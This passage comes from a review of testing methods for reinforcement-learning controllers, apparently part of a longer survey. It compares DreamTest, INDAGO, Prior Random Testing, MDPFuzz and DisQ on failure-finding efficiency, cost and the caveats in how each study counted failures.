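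|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Only 2% to 10% of all labels changed, but most labels were passes. Judging by the failure rates that Xu and colleagues report, about 60% of the recorded failures in parking and humanoid control, and nearly 40% of those in driving, were no longer failures. DreamTest still had the best average accuracy with the new labels.

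Outdated labels may not explain all the changes. Almost as many recorded passes turned into failures as failures into passes, whereas few passes would have become failures if further training had simply improved the humanoid policy. Chance could account for many of the changes. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once with the finished policy, so they can't tell whether a result changed because the policy did or because the configuration fails only some of the time.

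The other fault was counting old failures as discoveries. A search that starts from recorded failures can return the same configurations unchanged. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm with ten DreamTest models found 36.8 failures per session on average, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of recorded ones. A developer would want to know that the finished policy still fails in those configurations, but could find out by rerunning them, without a surrogate or a search. INDAGO can also start from recorded failures, so some of its reported 50% advantage may also come from replays.

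Even the stricter count is generous, because a configuration counts as new if any of its numbers differs after rounding to four decimal places. Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by how they unfolded, such as how the car drifted off the road. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm's 3.8 new failures fell into 1.1 groups on average. Ranking a pool of 3,000 random roads by their DreamTest scores produced 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. The researchers suggest that DreamTest identified the dangerous area around each recorded failure so precisely that the genetic algorithm never left it. Less accurate surrogates sometimes did better with this search, perhaps because their errors led it to search elsewhere.

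### When the world model is worth its cost

Training one world model took about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for driving, compared with less than ten minutes for INDAGO's classifier. The best results needed ten models, which take about ten hours to train for driving if trained one after another. Scoring a configuration with all ten takes about 10 ms.

For a single session in a fast simulator, that time might be better spent on random tests. A driving session of 50 runs with ranking took 25 to 30 minutes, or about half a minute per run, so ten hours would allow around 1,200 more runs. Random testing found fewer than one failure in 50 runs, but even at half a failure per 50 runs, those extra runs would find 12, as many as DreamTest found. The world model is worthwhile if the tester can reuse it for several sessions with the same policy or if each run takes a long time.

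The search method also affects how long testing takes. In the driving task, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours per session with either DreamTest or INDAGO's classifier, because most of its small changes produced invalid roads.

Xu and colleagues expect the largest savings in tests of physical robots and vehicles, but they ran all their experiments in simulators. A world model trained on simulated episodes also learns the simulator's errors. The policy may rely on the same errors, and neither episodes generated by the world model nor runs in that simulator would reveal this. A physical trial with 50 runs per method would be feasible and would show whether the ranking still works on hardware.

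### Testing the hardest starts first

Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, relies on a person's judgement about which starting states are hardest, and needs no surrogate, training records or reward. For example, a pole is harder to balance if it starts at an angle and is already moving, so the tester begins with extreme angles and speeds. The method also spreads its tests evenly, in case the judgement is wrong.

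For a single starting value between 0 and 1, the method chooses a point as far as possible from earlier tests. If those were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the middle of the largest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The edge at 1 is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, so the next test is close to 1 and the one after that is close to 0.5. With several starting values, the method first sets the one with the largest gap, then sets the next using only earlier tests in which the first value was similar. Because the method favours the edges of the range, the tester rearranges the range to put the middle first if the hardest starts are there.

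The researchers compared the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. The policies had to balance a pole, land a spacecraft, drive an underpowered car out of a valley and keep a humanoid walking. The table also shows how many random tests would be expected to find a failure, calculated from each policy's failure rate over 100,000 tests.

| | Pole | Lander | Car in valley | Humanoid |
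|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Random testing, expected | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Lin and colleagues report a saving of over 50% compared with random testing, and their measured averages support this for all four tasks. On the humanoid task, however, random testing happened to need somewhat more tests than the expected 893. Measured against that expected number, the saving is about 41%. For the other three tasks, it is at least 75% by either measure.

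MDPFuzz's results depended on whether low returns occurred near the failures. With the pole, all successful episodes have the same return, and MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. With the lander, some safe landings had low returns, which led the search away from the crashes. In the valley, starts with low returns surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after only 96 tests. MDPFuzz's test count doesn't appear to include the 2,000 preparatory runs it received.

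In the valley, the researchers' judgement was slightly off. They expected the car to have the most trouble starting at the bottom with no speed, but the failures lay some way up the slope. Prior Random Testing still did much better than random testing because it had spread its tests around the middle.

For the three simpler tasks, Lin and colleagues trained policies with eight different algorithms and mapped where each one failed. Many failures formed clusters, and within a task the clusters tended to occur in the expected areas whichever algorithm had trained the policy. This supports Uesato and colleagues' assumption that related policies fail in related ways. Isolated failures also occurred outside those areas, and only the evenly spread tests could find them.

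No experiment has compared Prior Random Testing with DreamTest. Lin and colleagues left out INDAGO, which depends on training records, and they measured the tests needed for one failure rather than the number of failures in 50 tests. Their policies were also much more reliable. Their humanoid failed in about 0.1% of random tests, whereas Xu and colleagues' humanoid fell in about 6.6% of the configurations they reran. It would be sensible to try the hardest starts first, since that needs no preparation, and to train a surrogate only if runs are resource-intensive and training records exist.

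### Several policies that have to cooperate

Controllers that share a task can fail together even when each takes a reasonable action. For example, two robots may both give way, so that neither moves. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for such failures by comparing the policies' predictions of what will happen.

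DisQ works with policies trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each possible action. The policies receive the same reward, so their estimates for the best available action should be similar. If one policy's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is badly wrong. DisQ adds up these differences over all pairs of policies. In the main experiments, it measured the total for 25 random starts and then ran only new starts whose total exceeded the 90th percentile of those 25. Checking a start takes one forward pass per policy and no simulation.

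Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its return was among the worst 5% in random testing. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%, which is the baseline for judging the other methods. The table shows the percentage of each method's episodes that failed, for four of the 16 set-ups.

| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
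| One agent directs another to a landmark | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover two landmarks | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies | Shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 set-ups when used with random testing, but in only eight when used with the genetic algorithm. It is therefore a useful filter for random starts, but the evidence for combining it with a genetic search is weak.

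DisQ checks only the start of an episode, and many disagreements develop later. With two agents, two landmarks and separate networks, 22% of the failures began with a large disagreement, 60% developed one during the episode and 18% never had one. In the zombie game, most failures never had one, so checking throughout the episode would also have missed them. The method also can't test policies that don't estimate returns, such as those trained by pure policy-gradient methods.

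It is unclear how many of the failures were failures of coordination, because a low return can also result from one agent's mistake. Gross and colleagues checked for collisions in the task with two landmarks. With a shared network, collisions occurred in 22.1% of the failed episodes and 15.9% of the others. Since only 5% of episodes counted as failures, more than nine in ten episodes with a collision counted as passes. The main experiment's results match those for a version of the reward that appears to contain no collision penalty. For real robots, a tester would need a separate oracle that reports every collision. The tasks were also simple games with points or figures on a grid, so the results give only a first indication of how DisQ would work with vehicles.

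### Which tests for image classifiers still work

The rule of three, importance sampling, search-based testing and surrogates all carry over, because they need only configurations and the results of runs. Xu and colleagues even used the types of surrogate found in SAMOTA as rivals to DreamTest, and one of them was the best rival in the driving task. (Reinforcement learning can also serve as the tester, as in MORLOT, whatever method trained the controller.)

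Accuracy on a labelled dataset isn't a suitable measure for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because several different actions may be right. A similar problem affects DeepXplore, which looks for errors by comparing several networks and treating a disagreement as a sign of a fault. When classifiers disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong, but two policies can steer differently and both reach the parking space.

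The tester can still use altered images to check whether light fog changes the policy's action, but a changed action is a fault only if it leads to a worse outcome. To find that out, the tester has to run the whole episode with the fog, as *Mind the Gap!* did with its lane-keeping networks.

Tests with altered images rely on the idea that some changes shouldn't affect the right answer, and this idea also works for whole episodes. Eniser and colleagues showed that a policy can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. If a car parks among six others but crashes when the tester removes one, the tester has found a failure without needing a label. The failure was also avoidable, since the actions that worked among six cars would have worked among five.
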